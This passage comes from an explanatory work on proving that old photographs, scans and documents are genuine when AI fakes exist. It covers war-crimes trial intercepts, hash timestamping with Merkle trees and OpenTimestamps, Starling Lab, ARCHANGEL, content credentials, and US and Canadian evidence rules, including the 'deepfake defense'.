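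A genuine notebook can also contain wrong words. At the trial of the VRS commander Ratko Mladić, his lawyer pointed out that one transcript has Mladić, a Serb, using a Croatian form of the word "evacuate". Butler suggested that the soldier who wrote it down may have been a Croat. That explanation is sensible, but it means the notebook is not a word-for-word record, and a conviction can depend on a single word. The judges treated the intercepts with caution and looked for supporting evidence elsewhere.

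A second recording of the same conversation can help show that a tape is genuine. Prosecutors at Krstić's trial had a tape from 2 August 1995 on which he allegedly ordered the killing of captured men. A voice expert thought it would be very difficult for Bosnian Muslims to imitate Bosnian Serb speech, which made an imitation less likely but did not rule it out. IWPR's *Srebrenica Trial* reports that a tape of the same conversation from another listening post then turned up. The defence still challenged prosecutors over when they had obtained the recordings and why they had not used them earlier.

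The verdicts in the separate trials partly depend on the same notebooks, the same witnesses and sometimes each other, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent investigations. Under a tribunal rule quoted in an ICTY decision, judges could accept a document as authentic because an earlier trial had authenticated and admitted it. Frease and Butler also gave evidence in more than one of the trials. The VRS fuel paper would be good evidence even if there had been only one trial.

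## Hash registries, timestamps and signed credentials for scans

A picture in an old newspaper is hard to change because many unconnected libraries have copies of the page. Most scans have no such protection, because the only list of their hashes may be in the archive's own database. An archive can protect its scans by publishing the hashes somewhere outside its control, with a date that nobody can change later. This creates a trusted timestamp, which proves that a file with a particular hash existed by that date.

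The archive could print the hash of a single scan in a newspaper advertisement, but doing this for every scan in a collection would be expensive. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, described a cheaper method that is still standard. Software joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the archive only has to publish the last hash, known as the root.

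### A tree with four scans

The invented county record office scanned 412 negatives in 2015 and wants to timestamp the scans of four of them, numbers 211 to 214. Real hashes are too long to work with on paper, so this example uses two-digit hashes for the four files: 17, 46, 61 and 29. To combine two hashes, the office multiplies the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits.

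| Hashes combined | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 211 and 212 | 3 × 17 + 7 × 46 = 373 | 73 |
| 213 and 214 | 3 × 61 + 7 × 29 = 386 | 86 |
| The two results | 3 × 73 + 7 × 86 = 821 | 21 |

The office publishes the root, 21, in 2015. In 2026 someone claims that number 214, the bridge with troops, is an AI fake. The archivist gives the doubter the scan and two other hashes, 61 and 73, and explains that both go on the left. The doubter can then check the date without trusting the office:

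1. Compute the hash of the scan, which is 29.
2. Combine 61 and 29 to get 86.
3. Combine 73 and 86 to get 21.
4. Look up the root that the office published in 2015 and see that it is also 21.

If somebody had painted extra soldiers into the scan and the new file had the hash 30, the same steps would give 93 and then 70. With two-digit hashes, a forger could make small changes until the hash came out as 21, which would take about a hundred tries. A modern 256-bit hash has about 10^77 possible values, so finding a match this way would take far too many tries to be practical.

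The doubter doesn't need to see the other scans, which helps if some of them are confidential. The proof also stays short as the collection grows. With all 412 scans in the tree, proving one would take at most nine other hashes. A million scans would raise that to 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes.

In a dispute, the picture in circulation will usually be a small JPEG that matches no registered hash. The archivist then has to produce the file from 2015, prove its date, and let people compare the two pictures. This works only if the office still has that exact file. If a colleague saved over it in 2019 while adding a caption, the hash has changed and the timestamp is useless. Timestamping scans of the sleeves, the contact sheets and the caption book on the same day also helps, since a forger would have to make all of them consistent.

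### Publishing the root

Bayer and colleagues suggested printing root hashes in newspapers, which libraries would keep on microfilm. Surety, a company founded by two of them, published a weekly hash in *The New York Times*. Another option is a timestamping authority, a company or public body that signs the hash together with the time. This is quick, but anyone checking the timestamp has to trust the authority's clock and its control of its secret key.

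Many newer projects use the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy. The network adds a block of transactions about every ten minutes, and each block includes a hash of the previous one. To change an old block, someone would have to redo the computing work for that block and every later one, faster than the rest of the network adds new blocks. Peter Todd designed OpenTimestamps, a free service that collects hashes from many users into one Merkle tree and puts the root into a Bitcoin transaction. Todd expects the time in a block to be right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly within a day. That is accurate enough for disputes about whether a scan is older than image generators.

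OpenTimestamps gives the user a receipt in about a second, but that receipt is incomplete. The rest of the proof is available only after Bitcoin confirms the transaction, usually within a few hours, and the user then has to download it from a public server. An archive that keeps only the first receipt depends on someone else's server still running when it needs to verify the timestamp, which may be decades later.

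Proofs do go missing. In 2017 Todd timestamped some 750 million files from the Internet Archive, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. Digital Journal's *Internet Archive 'carbon dated' using Bitcoin technology* reports that they included books, films and documents, but that the work on saved web pages was unfinished. Each file needs about 30 other hashes to connect it to the root. A Mastodon user called verpcr later pointed out that the page with these timestamps had been down for more than five years. The root is still in the blockchain, but no one can show that a file is connected to it without those hashes.

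Hash functions also weaken with age. Researchers found a way to make two different files with the same hash for MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1, a stronger function, in 2017. Bayer and colleagues had already proposed that, before the old function fails, the archive should timestamp the file and the old proof together using a better function. They had earlier thought that renewing the proof alone would be enough, but corrected the mistake. If a forger had prepared two files with the same old hash, a proof renewed without the file would fit both.

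A timestamp proves only that this exact file existed by a certain date, as a copy printed in a dated newspaper would. To show that a file was made *after* a date, it has to contain something that nobody could have predicted before then, which is why kidnappers photograph hostages with that day's newspaper. A timestamp from 2015 can't show that a scan came from a negative, that the negative is from 1944 or that the troops in it were at a particular bridge. An AI image made last week can have a valid timestamp from last week.

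### The Panama slides

Christopher Morris photographed the US invasion of Panama in December 1989 on Ektachrome slide film. Starling Lab, a partnership between Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, digitised 131 of the slides. Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* explains that the lab's software computed a hash for each file as it entered the system, signed statements about the file, and timestamped them through OpenTimestamps.

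A simplified example in the article shows a statement called "time_created" with the value 22 December 1989, 06:14 UTC. The date beside it is 3 November 2024, and the Bitcoin proof that follows establishes that the statement existed by about November 2024. The 1989 date is a signed claim, and the signature and timestamp would have passed the same checks if the signer had typed 1979.

The example also shows how easily errors get into such claims. In Panama, 06:14 UTC was 1:14 in the morning, an unlikely time to shoot slide film without a flash. If the example uses real data, somebody probably entered local time as UTC. Another sample record lists the same minute in 1989 as the TIFF file's "last modified" time, decades before anyone scanned the slide. These times may be placeholders, but a researcher in 2060 could not tell from the cryptography whether they were.

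Starling Lab's main idea is to protect the connections between records as well as the files. Its system links "Soldier Screaming" to a contact sheet, a recording of Morris describing the events, and a scan of his press pass. Each link is a separate signed statement of a relationship, such as "is a contact sheet of". Users can add entries to the database but can't overwrite old ones, so the earlier version stays visible after a correction. The files are on storage networks that locate them by hash instead of web address.

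These links address a common problem, in which someone could remove the caption from the picture of Cabacar and say it shows a different war. According to the article, isolating the picture breaks the cryptographic bond and immediately signals tampering. But only people who use Starling Lab's viewer or another checking tool see that signal. Someone who sees a screenshot on Facebook gets no warning, and to check it they would first have to find the archived version, perhaps with a reverse image search.

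The linked records aren't equally useful. The contact sheet can show the frames around the picture, the press pass supports Morris's account that he had access, and the testimony adds details that someone else could check. But all three come from Morris, so they aren't independent evidence. The archive also has pages from *Time* magazine, and the supporting documents describe Cabacar's actions, for which he was approved for a Bronze Star. A dated issue of *Time* containing the picture would be much better evidence against AI generation than the 2024 timestamp, because libraries had copies decades before image generators existed. Signing a link to the magazine makes it easier to find but doesn't make it stronger evidence.

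The viewer uses traffic lights for three questions: whether the file has changed, who signed it, and when it was secured. This is sensible for people who don't read hashes, but they could take a green light for time as confirmation that the original dates from 1989.

The pilot covers a tiny part of Morris's work. He has nearly 700,000 images from 40 years and keeps them in filing cabinets that can be loaded into a truck within an hour if a hurricane comes. Adam Silvia, a photography curator at the Library of Congress, told Starling Lab that at least one photojournalist a week offers the library an archive, but that it can acquire only one every five years. That is about one in every 260 offers. Most of these photographers' pictures will therefore never be listed in an accession register, and timestamping their scans is one of the few things they can do without an institution.

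### ARCHANGEL and video that changes format

Archives sometimes have to convert video files because formats go out of use, and each conversion gives the file a new hash even if the film looks the same. Project ARCHANGEL, which ran in Britain from 2017 to 2019, tried to solve this problem. It involved the University of Surrey, the UK National Archives, the Open Data Institute and the University of Exeter. The project's first paper, *ARCHANGEL* (2018), proposed storing hashes and descriptions of documents on a blockchain while the documents stayed in the archive. *ARCHANGEL* (Bui, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) adapted the design for video, partly because the National Archives receives recordings of Supreme Court proceedings and holds them for five years before release.

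Their system uses neural networks in place of an ordinary hash:

1. Split the video into blocks of about 30 seconds.
2. Convert the video into 50 other versions with different formats, frame rates and quality.
3. Train a network to give nearly the same short code to every version of a block, and different codes to different blocks. A second network does this for the sound.
4. Store the codes on the shared ledger, with the largest difference that a harmless conversion caused. Store an ordinary hash of the networks too, so that nobody can swap them.
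5. To check a later copy, compute its codes again. If a block differs by more than the stored limit, the system reports that part of the video as altered.

Bui and colleagues tested this on 33 videos. For each one they made 100 versions with between one and ten seconds cut out, and 100 in which white noise replaced a passage of similar length. The system caught 92.5 per cent of the alterations to court hearings, 82.3 per cent of those to recent Olympic footage, and 75.6 per cent of those to television footage of the 1992 Olympics. The 1992 footage is the closest to a pre-digital record. Its poor quality meant that even harmless conversions changed the codes a lot, so the system had to tolerate larger differences and missed more alterations.

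The system struggled with changes shorter than two seconds, and cutting the word "not" out of a recorded judgment would remove well under one second. A forger is also unlikely to insert white noise, and the tests did not include a replaced face or a cloned voice. In a comparison that used only the pictures from 12 videos, the best version correctly passed 95.5 per cent of the harmless conversions. At that rate, an archive that converted 100,000 videos would have 4,500 false alarms to check, although adding the sound might reduce the number.

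National archives in Britain, Estonia and Norway ran the ledger together, approving new entries by majority. The reasoning is that the archives of independent countries are unlikely to conspire to rewrite it. But the trial network had four more approving computers for debugging and control, so the archives ran only three of the seven. The researchers probably ran the other four, which would have let them outvote all three countries, a flaw that a permanent system would have to fix.

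Murray and Sternfeld point out that the design depends on several institutions cooperating, ideally far apart, and that each needs staff and equipment to install, maintain and upgrade the system. The networks for each video clip took several hours to train and needed 100 to 200 megabytes of storage. The archives would also have to keep those networks working for decades, and Bui and colleagues noted that no open standard existed for preserving them. An archive that can no longer run a network can't use the codes it produced, whereas anybody can still compute an ordinary hash.

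ARCHANGEL is also designed to detect only changes made after a video arrives at the archive. Bui and colleagues state that they trust the video at that point. For a 1972 newsreel that an archive digitised in 2019, other evidence is needed to cover the 47 years before.

### The argument for a deadline

Mansoor Ahmed-Rengers, the founder of the British company OpenOrigins, thinks archives have to register their holdings before fakes can no longer be detected. Ahmed-Rengers (2023) argues in *To protect future newsrooms from AI fakery* that detection must eventually fail because developers keep correcting the flaws that detectors look for. He expected this to happen for photographs within 24 months, by October 2025. He wrote that if an archive could not prove that a picture existed before then, "you can never again prove that it is real", and the archive would lose all its value. Starling Lab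 quotes the same passage to explain its own work.

The article appeared in Press Gazette as "partner content", and OpenOrigins sells the remedy, a service called Archive Anchoring. The service fingerprints each item, records the fingerprint on a shared ledger and has a network of outside parties verify it. In June 2024 the British news producer ITN agreed to register its archive of more than a million clips. *ITN signs deal to protect video archive from AI and license content* (Tobitt, 2024) describes only the companies' plans. OpenOrigins' commercial interest is a reason to check whether archives really face a deadline, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

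The forecast was fairly good. Detection has become unreliable, since people now do little better than chance at spotting AI images and many detectors make too many errors to settle a dispute. But the best systems still catch many fakes.

The conclusion is much weaker. A timestamp is evidence that a scan is genuine because few fakes could have had one by the same date. How few depends on how easy the fake was to make before then and whether anyone had a reason to make it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a dispute over a scan begins in 2035, and 5 per cent of genuine scans of this kind have a timestamp from each of the dates below.

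| Latest date the timestamp allows | Fakes with such a timestamp | Likelihood ratio if the scan has one | Likelihood ratio if it has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.01% | 500 | 0.95 |
| 2024 | 0.5% | 10 | 0.95 |
| 2034 | 2.5% | 2 | 0.97 |

Timestamps become gradually weaker evidence of authenticity the later they were made. Even a photograph with a 2015 timestamp could have been altered in Photoshop or a darkroom. A believable small portrait became easy to fake several years before a believable minute of crowd footage with sound, so no single cut-off date can apply to all records.

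The last column weakens the argument more. A missing timestamp hardly lowers the odds that a scan is genuine, because most genuine scans don't have one. The owner can still produce the negative, or find the picture in a 1962 newspaper. Ahmed-Rengers could correctly reply that the newspaper is itself proof that the picture existed before AI. But then archives that never registered a hash can still have the proof he considers essential, and it may not be found until years from now.

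A late timestamp can also be valuable if it comes before the motive to forge. Suppose that a local archive timestamps a school photograph in 2026 and one of the children becomes prime minister in 2050. AI could easily have made the picture in 2026, but nobody would have known which child to put in it. Todd similarly argues that someone is unlikely to have tampered with a saved web page before they knew there would be a lawsuit. But a patient forger could timestamp many fakes now and reveal only the useful ones later. Todd mentions a small version of this trick, in which someone timestamps two conflicting records of the same chat. An archive that timestamps everything it scans and publishes the number of files is harder to suspect of this.

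Ahmed-Rengers also thinks that adding a few synthetic images to an archive would destroy all trust in it. But historians still use the UK National Archives, which found 29 forgeries in its files in 2005. They are more careful about sensational papers that no other evidence supports, which is reasonable.

OpenOrigins' founder is closest to being right about records that survive only as files. If a family scanned its albums in 2010 and then lost them in a flood, no laboratory can examine the prints, and a timestamp may be the best new evidence the family can get. The same is true of a newsreel that an archive digitised before the film decayed. It makes sense to timestamp such files this year rather than next, and OpenTimestamps does it for free. OpenOrigins still offers to anchor archives in 2026, although its founder's deadline has passed. The offer is hard to reconcile with the claim that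 those archives are already beyond proof, but it is reasonable if the value of anchoring declines gradually.

If registries became widely used, the argument would become more accurate. Suppose that 95 per cent of genuine scans had a timestamp by 2034 and 2.5 per cent of fakes did. A missing timestamp would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, which lowers the odds twentyfold. The scans without one would mostly come from families and small archives that had never heard of the system. Anyone who promotes registries should therefore make sure that these families and archives can use them.

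### Credentials for digitised collections

Unlike a timestamp, content credentials can identify the library that made the scan, because the library signs a description of the file. *2025 Content Credentials Progress Report* (Zellner, Sluzenski and Warner, 2025) lists the fields that Northwestern University in Illinois plans to include in this description: host institution, terms of use, title, date, format, creator and location of the original item. The plans also include a permanent identifier that leads back to the library's online catalogue, even if the library later changes its software.

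Most of these fields come from the catalogue. If the catalogue dates a negative to 1944, the credential will too, and a valid signature will show that Northwestern gave that date, not that the date is right. The credential is still useful because someone who finds the picture on social media can learn which library has the original and ask to see it.

A credential can also include a standard label for the type of source. IPTC's *Digital Source Type* has labels for film negatives, for transparent positives such as Morris's slides, and for prints and other material that isn't transparent. These labels have existed since 2008, but they don't distinguish an original negative from a copy negative made by photographing a print, so the library would have to explain that in words. IPTC also has labels for edits by people and edits with generative AI, so a family or library could mark an AI-restored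 portrait differently from the plain scan.

Zellner and colleagues describe two ways to deliver a credential. A library can embed it in the file, or store it separately and provide a link. The Northwestern report calls these "hard binding" and "soft binding", but C2PA's standard uses the terms differently. There, a hard binding is a hash of the content, and a soft binding is a fingerprint or watermark that helps software find a lost credential. A separate credential is easier to correct, for example when a historian finds that the catalogue names the wrong village. But if someone saves the picture without the link, nothing in the file leads to the credential. An embedded credential is downloaded with the file, though many websites remove it when someone posts the picture.

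Many library websites use image servers that produce a new file whenever a reader zooms in or asks for a smaller picture, and a signature on the archive's master file doesn't cover these copies. In its guide for news publishers, IPTC (2026) recommends signing every size and setting up publishing systems so that they don't strip the credentials. Where stripping is unavoidable, it suggests fingerprints or invisible watermarks, which can survive cropping and screenshots and which software can use to look up the credential in a registry. However, a fingerprint that tolerates small changes may also match a copy in which someone has replaced one face, so the viewer still has to compare the copy with the library's version.

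Signing also needs a certificate. Through an existing agreement, Northwestern can get a free certificate of the type normally used for signing email, but nobody at the university had ever generated one. If it needs a document-signing certificate instead, it will have to buy one. A valid signature may not be enough, since verification tools also check whether the signer is on a trust list. According to Quinn's (2025) slides for IPTC, C2PA would freeze its interim list on 1 January 2026, ten days after the date of Northwestern's report. Under the newer system, approved software or hardware signs the credential, and a publisher uses a second certificate to add its name.

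According to IPTC, that second certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and most of the expense is in fitting the signing system into existing work. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers that checking tools can use to recognise their certificates, but a university library would need to be on another list. Certificates also expire long before archives stop needing them. Quinn notes that files signed while an old certificate was valid will continue to pass under the older trust rules. To show that it signed a file while the certificate was valid, the library needs a trusted timestamp on the signature, another use of timestamps that Bayer and colleagues proposed in 1992.

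Wider use of signed credentials could make people trust unsigned scans less. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. The World Privacy Forum warns that a missing credential can already lower trust under C2PA's system. Judging old photographs this way would cast doubt on nearly every genuine scan now online, because almost none are signed.

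### What is running in 2026

At the end of 2025, Northwestern had mock-ups and a list of fields, but no working system. It planned first to combine the technical data that scanners and outside contractors produce, and later to build a test system, try out signatures and ask users for their opinions. Zellner and colleagues report unease in the field about Adobe's influence over the tools. They recommend C2PA anyway, because the infrastructure exists and many organisations support it.

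The Library of Congress has led a discussion group on the subject since January 2025. *C2PA for G+LAM* (Murray and Potter, 2025) lists early ideas, such as using credentials to reduce the paperwork for certified copies and to document which institution looks after a file. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray) adds questions about digitising sound recordings and about files that arrive without credentials. A reader commented that attackers can get around C2PA and that simpler methods exist. The Library replied that C2PA was only one option and that the group would look at others. On 26 August 2026, a related federal working group issued FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a set of draft recommendations for comment, with contributors from the Library and the Smithsonian Institution. The work described here consists of guidance and planning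 rather than signed collections.

At least one museum, SFO Museum at San Francisco's airport, has begun signing the "vector embeddings" it publishes, as *Asserting claims* (cope, June 2026) describes. These are lists of numbers that software computes from an item so that a computer can find similar ones. The signature shows that the museum issued the numbers, which is different from signing a scan.

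IPTC's July 2026 list of public uses of signed credentials includes France Télévisions' daily news broadcasts, several cameras and phones, and IPTC's own blog pictures. It also includes OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft, which attach credentials to images that their AI tools generate. It includes no library or archive that signs scans of its collections, though a list for the news industry might miss one. An AI-generated photograph of 1944 may therefore come with a signed, accurate record of its origin, while an archive's scan of a real one has none.

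## How courts decide whether an old record is genuine

Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have largely copied, the party that offers an exhibit (the proponent) has to authenticate it by producing evidence that it is what the proponent says it is. Courts don't require a credential, a hash or a timestamp before a jury can see an old photograph. The other party (the opponent) can still dispute in front of the jury that the exhibit is genuine.

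In a hypothetical case, a town sues a chemical company over polluted ground. The town has a 1964 photograph that seems to show workers burying drums behind the company's plant. A local newspaper photographer took it, and the county historical society has held the negative since 1987. The town also has a 1964 letter in which the plant's foreman tells his brother that his crew has buried forty drums. The company's lawyer tells the judge that anyone can make such things with AI, but offers no evidence that the photograph or letter was made that way.

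### A low threshold

Rule 901(a) requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the exhibit is what the proponent claims. A photograph meets this requirement if a reasonable jury could find it more likely genuine than not, even if the judge doesn't believe it is genuine. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is genuine. If reasonable jurors could look at the same evidence and put the chance above 50 per cent, the photograph meets the requirement and the jury decides whether it is genuine.

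The company lawyer's remark changes almost nothing at this stage, because a lawyer's statement isn't evidence and the town doesn't have to rule out every way of faking a photograph. The availability of cheap fakes may slightly lower the prior odds that the photograph is genuine, but it does the same for every exhibit in the case.

A low threshold also lets some forgeries through. Lawyers have long accepted this because the jury hears both sides before it decides. But the experiments on AI images suggest that jurors who judge a picture by looking at it will do little better than chance, so they need to hear where it came from.

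### Witnesses, comparisons and telling details

Rule 901(b) lists ten examples of evidence that is enough to authenticate an exhibit, and a proponent can combine them. The simplest is testimony from a witness who knows what the exhibit is. For a photograph, the witness can be anyone who saw the scene and can say that the picture shows it accurately, so it doesn't matter if the photographer is dead. A man who worked at the plant at 23 would be 85 in 2026, and he could say that the yard and the drums looked as they do in the picture.

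However, someone who remembers a scene can't tell whether a camera or an image generator made a picture of it. The old worker could answer the claim that AI made the picture much better if he had also seen a print in 1964. The historical society's archivist could answer it better still by producing the accession register from 1987.

The foreman's daughter could identify his handwriting in the letter if she didn't learn to recognise it for the lawsuit. An expert or the jurors could also compare it with other samples of his writing, but the town has to authenticate those samples first. That requirement is sensible because the Hitler diaries passed a handwriting test partly because it relied on forged samples. If the letter itself is in court, an examiner can look at the ink and the dents from the pen. If only a scan survives, experts and jurors can compare only the shapes of the characters,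 which an image generator could have copied from the same samples.

A judge can also authenticate a letter by considering its contents together with the circumstances. If a foreman's letter from 1964 mentions his brother's broken truck, and a garage bill for the repair survives from that month, a forger would have needed to know about the truck. AI can write a believable letter from that year, but someone would have to tell it about the repair. That person would probably be a relative, so it helps to know whether any relative stands to gain from the lawsuit.

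### Ancient documents

Rule 901(b)(8) helps when no witness is left. The proponent has to show three things about a document:

1. It is at least 20 years old.
2. It was in a place where a genuine one would probably be.
3. Its condition gives no reason to suspect that it isn't authentic.

The foreman's letter should be among his brother's papers, because the brother would have received it. If it turned up in the foreman's own attic, the town would have to explain why, perhaps that he never posted it.

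The rule doesn't require a full chain of custody. In *United States v. Kairys* (1986), the government relied on an SS personnel form from a Soviet archive to show that a man living in Chicago had been a guard at a Nazi labour camp. The appeals court held that the government needed to show only that a Soviet archive was a likely place for captured German records. Whether the form described the right man was a question of how much weight to give it. The defence lawyers at the Khmer Rouge tribunal wanted to know about every earlier holder of a document, an objection that would also have failed under this rule.

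The condition about place gives little protection against a planted document, since the forged Himmler papers were in the files where genuine ones would have been. Proof of age can also be circular, because it may come from the date at the top of the page and the look of the paper, both of which AI can imitate in a scan. An unsupported claim that AI made the document doesn't defeat the ancient-documents rule, but it gives a judge good reason to ask for proof of age from outside the document. The rule's text lists documents and data compilations but not photographs, so the town would be unwise to rely on it alone for the picture.

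Courts count the 20 years back from the day a party offers the document, so the rule covers newer material every year. A fake "old letter" that someone generated and saved in 2023 will be old enough in 2043, and by then it may have spent those 20 years in a folder where a genuine scan would be.

### Whether the jury may believe what the letter says

Even an authentic letter may be hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts normally exclude hearsay because the other side can't question the person who made the statement. The town wants to use the foreman's letter to prove that his crew buried forty drums, so it needs an exception.

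Rule 803(16) provides a hearsay exception for statements in documents prepared before 1 January 1998, once the proponent has established their authenticity. Until December 2017, the exception covered any document at least 20 years old. The rulemakers replaced that requirement with a fixed date because huge amounts of email and other electronic data were about to turn 20, and much of it was unreliable. They kept the 20-year period for authentication. A letter from 2003 can therefore be authenticated as an ancient document, but its age does not exempt its contents from the hearsay rule.

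Under the official note on the 2017 change, a letter written in 1995 and scanned much later still counts as a 1995 document. But the exception doesn't cover statements added after the cut-off. If a family uses AI to restore a faded letter and the software fills in three missing words, those words are new, so the family's lawyer should offer the unrestored scan.

The picture of the drums raises no hearsay problem, because a photograph normally contains no statement. But hearsay becomes a problem if the town wants to use a caption on the back, such as "Acme crew burying waste, May 1964", to prove the date or the company's name.

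The two rules about old documents can matter a great deal in lawsuits against asbestos companies. For decades, plaintiffs have relied on letters from the 1930s that were in a vault at the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan. In one letter, the company's president, Sumner Simpson, wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". A federal appeals court accepted the letters as ancient documents in *Dartez v. Fibreboard* in 1985.

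The two rules together can do more harm when a letter is forged. Once the letter passes the low threshold for authenticity, the jury may also treat its contents as true, and nobody can question a foreman who died thirty years ago. An unsupported claim that AI made the letter doesn't prevent this either, although the company can tell the jury how little it knows about where the letter came from.

### Certificates instead of witnesses

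Rule 902 lists exhibits that need no authenticating witness, including certified copies of public records, certified business records, and printed material that purports to be a newspaper or periodical. If the local paper printed the photograph of the drums in 1964, the town can offer the library's bound volume without calling a librarian. The company can still argue that the newspaper is a fake, but it would have to explain why other libraries have the same page.

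Since 2017 the list has also included data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification, usually a comparison of hashes, confirmed the copy. A technician at the historical society could certify that the exhibit has the same hash as the file the society saved in 2015. Before the trial, the town has to give the company the certificate and a chance to inspect the data.

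The certificate would spare the technician from appearing in court, but it shows only that the exhibit matches the file. Like a timestamp, it doesn't show that the file is a faithful scan of the negative, or that the negative is from 1964. An unsupported claim that the image is AI-generated therefore doesn't contradict the certificate. If the society can also prove that it saved the file in 2015, the certificate helps rule out a recent image generator as the source.

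### Copies and lost originals

To prove what a photograph or letter contains, a party normally needs the original. The rules count both a negative and any print made from it as originals, which is a looser definition than an archivist would use. A duplicate is a copy made by a process that accurately reproduces the original, such as an ordinary scan. Under Rule 1003, a duplicate is as admissible as the original unless there is "a genuine question" about the original's authenticity or using the copy would be unfair.

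A claim that AI made the record seems most likely to succeed under this rule, because the opponent can argue that the existence of image generators raises a genuine question about every scan. The Iowa Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2026, under a state rule modelled on the federal one. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes the case, *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the recording.

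The defendant argued that the video was a copy and that AI can produce convincing fabrications. His lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court upheld both the decision to admit the video and the conviction. It also held that the woman's detailed testimony was enough to authenticate the video, although she was not awake to see the events and nobody could explain how the recording was made.

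*Amyda* isn't binding on federal courts, but its reasoning would apply just as well to the scan of the drums. The company would need evidence specific to this picture, such as a logo on the drums that dates from 1971 or a next frame on the roll that shows undisturbed ground.

Rule 1003 also fits some AI claims badly. It covers challenges to the authenticity of the original, but the company may accept that there was a real photograph of the yard and say that someone added the drums to the scan. If the company is right, the file isn't an accurate reproduction and so isn't a duplicate. Comparing the scan with the negative is the easiest way to settle this. Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) reports that judges often required negatives when photographic evidence was new, according to Hany Farid, the image forensics specialist who studied the Oswald photograph. The current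 rule doesn't require the town to bring the negative, but a lawyer who can get it and leaves it in the archive takes a needless risk. If the scan leaves out the edges of the film or the back of a print, the company would also have a reasonable argument that using only the copy is unfair.

If the originals are lost, Rule 1004 allows other evidence of what they contained, as long as the proponent didn't lose or destroy them in bad faith. A photocopy, a newspaper reproduction or a witness's description may be enough. The photographs Michael Thomas took of Virginia Giuffre's print in 2011 could qualify if nobody can find the print. An objection under Rule 1003 therefore matters most when the original still exists. Otherwise, courts can usually admit the copy under Rule 1004, and the dispute returns to authentication.

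The exception for bad faith can decide a case. Lee Seiler claimed that the giant walking machines in *The Empire Strikes Back* (1980) copied creatures he had drawn in 1976 and 1977. He had no originals, only "reconstructions" that he had registered for copyright in 1981. After a seven-day hearing, the trial judge found that Seiler had lost or destroyed the originals in bad faith and barred him from using the reconstructions. An appeals court agreed in *Seiler v. Lucasfilm* (1986). AI makes it much easier to produce a "copy" of something that never existed, and an owner who can't explain what happened to the original should expect the same suspicion.

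The company might go further and claim that the photograph never existed. Rule 1008 leaves that question to the jury, so a judge who has seen enough evidence to authenticate the scan shouldn't exclude it just because the company says AI generated it.

### Canada's rules for electronic documents

Canadian law reaches similar results through slightly different rules. Under the Canada Evidence Act, which covers criminal and other federal cases, a scan is an electronic document, and the party offering it needs evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what it purports to be. That party can satisfy the separate rule about originals by proving the integrity of the computer system that recorded or stored the file. The Act presumes integrity if the system was working properly and nobody offers evidence to the contrary, and a bare claim that the file was made with AI doesn't count as such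 evidence.

For a scan of an old negative, this has the same weakness as a certified hash. Somebody at a historical society can label a file wrongly even if the computer works perfectly.

Canadian courts have also had to decide how much alteration to accept. In *R. v. Nikolovski* (1996), a case about a videotape of a shop robbery, the Supreme Court said that a tape becomes admissible once someone establishes that it is unaltered and shows the crime scene. Taken literally, this would exclude a tape that an archive had cleaned up or converted. In *R. v. Bulldog* (2015), Alberta's Court of Appeal held that prosecutors must prove that a recording is substantially accurate and fair, not that it is unchanged. This is the better test for old records, because digitising a film always changes something.

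### Calling a real recording a deepfake

Lawyers have already tried to use the liar's dividend in court. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* calls this the "deepfake defense". In one of the best-known examples, a civil case in California, Walter Huang's family sued Tesla after he died in a 2018 crash while his car's Autopilot system was on. They wanted to ask Elon Musk about a recorded interview at a 2016 conference, in which he had praised the safety of Tesla's self-driving technology. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk couldn't remember the details and that, as a famous man, he was the subject of many deepfakes.

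In 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's argument that the recording might be fake "deeply troubling", because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for what they said in public. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about whether he had made the statements. The case settled in 2024. Tesla never produced any evidence that the recording was fake, and a conference audience had watched the interview.

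Asking the person under oath is easy and effective, but the people in an old record are often dead. Readers of the local paper in 1964 are a closer equivalent to the conference audience, because they could have seen the photograph of the drums and some of their copies may survive.

Lawyers can sometimes also suggest without evidence that a recording is fake after the judge has admitted it. Mitchell, writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes a trial in which defence lawyers asked a government agent whether AI might have manipulated a video. The judge allowed the questions over the prosecution's objection, even though the defence couldn't support its theory. Other judges have been stricter. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a ruling that barred a defendant from showing jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because he had no evidence that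 the messages in his case were fake. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defence after its lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

The stricter approach seems right. A lawyer who tells jurors that any picture might be AI-generated gives them no information about the picture in question, but may still affect the verdict. *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026) proposes new jury instructions to discourage the tactic.

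Some objections to real recordings deserve more attention. In the Eighth Circuit case *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, police received home security camera footage from someone connected to a potential suspect instead of collecting it from the server themselves. Parts of the footage were missing, including one gap of more than 22 minutes, and no witness explained the gaps or how the camera worked. The court refused to rehear the case in July 2026. A dissenting opinion argued that the gaps needed an explanation and that courts should require a stronger foundation for such footage now that AI can generate video.

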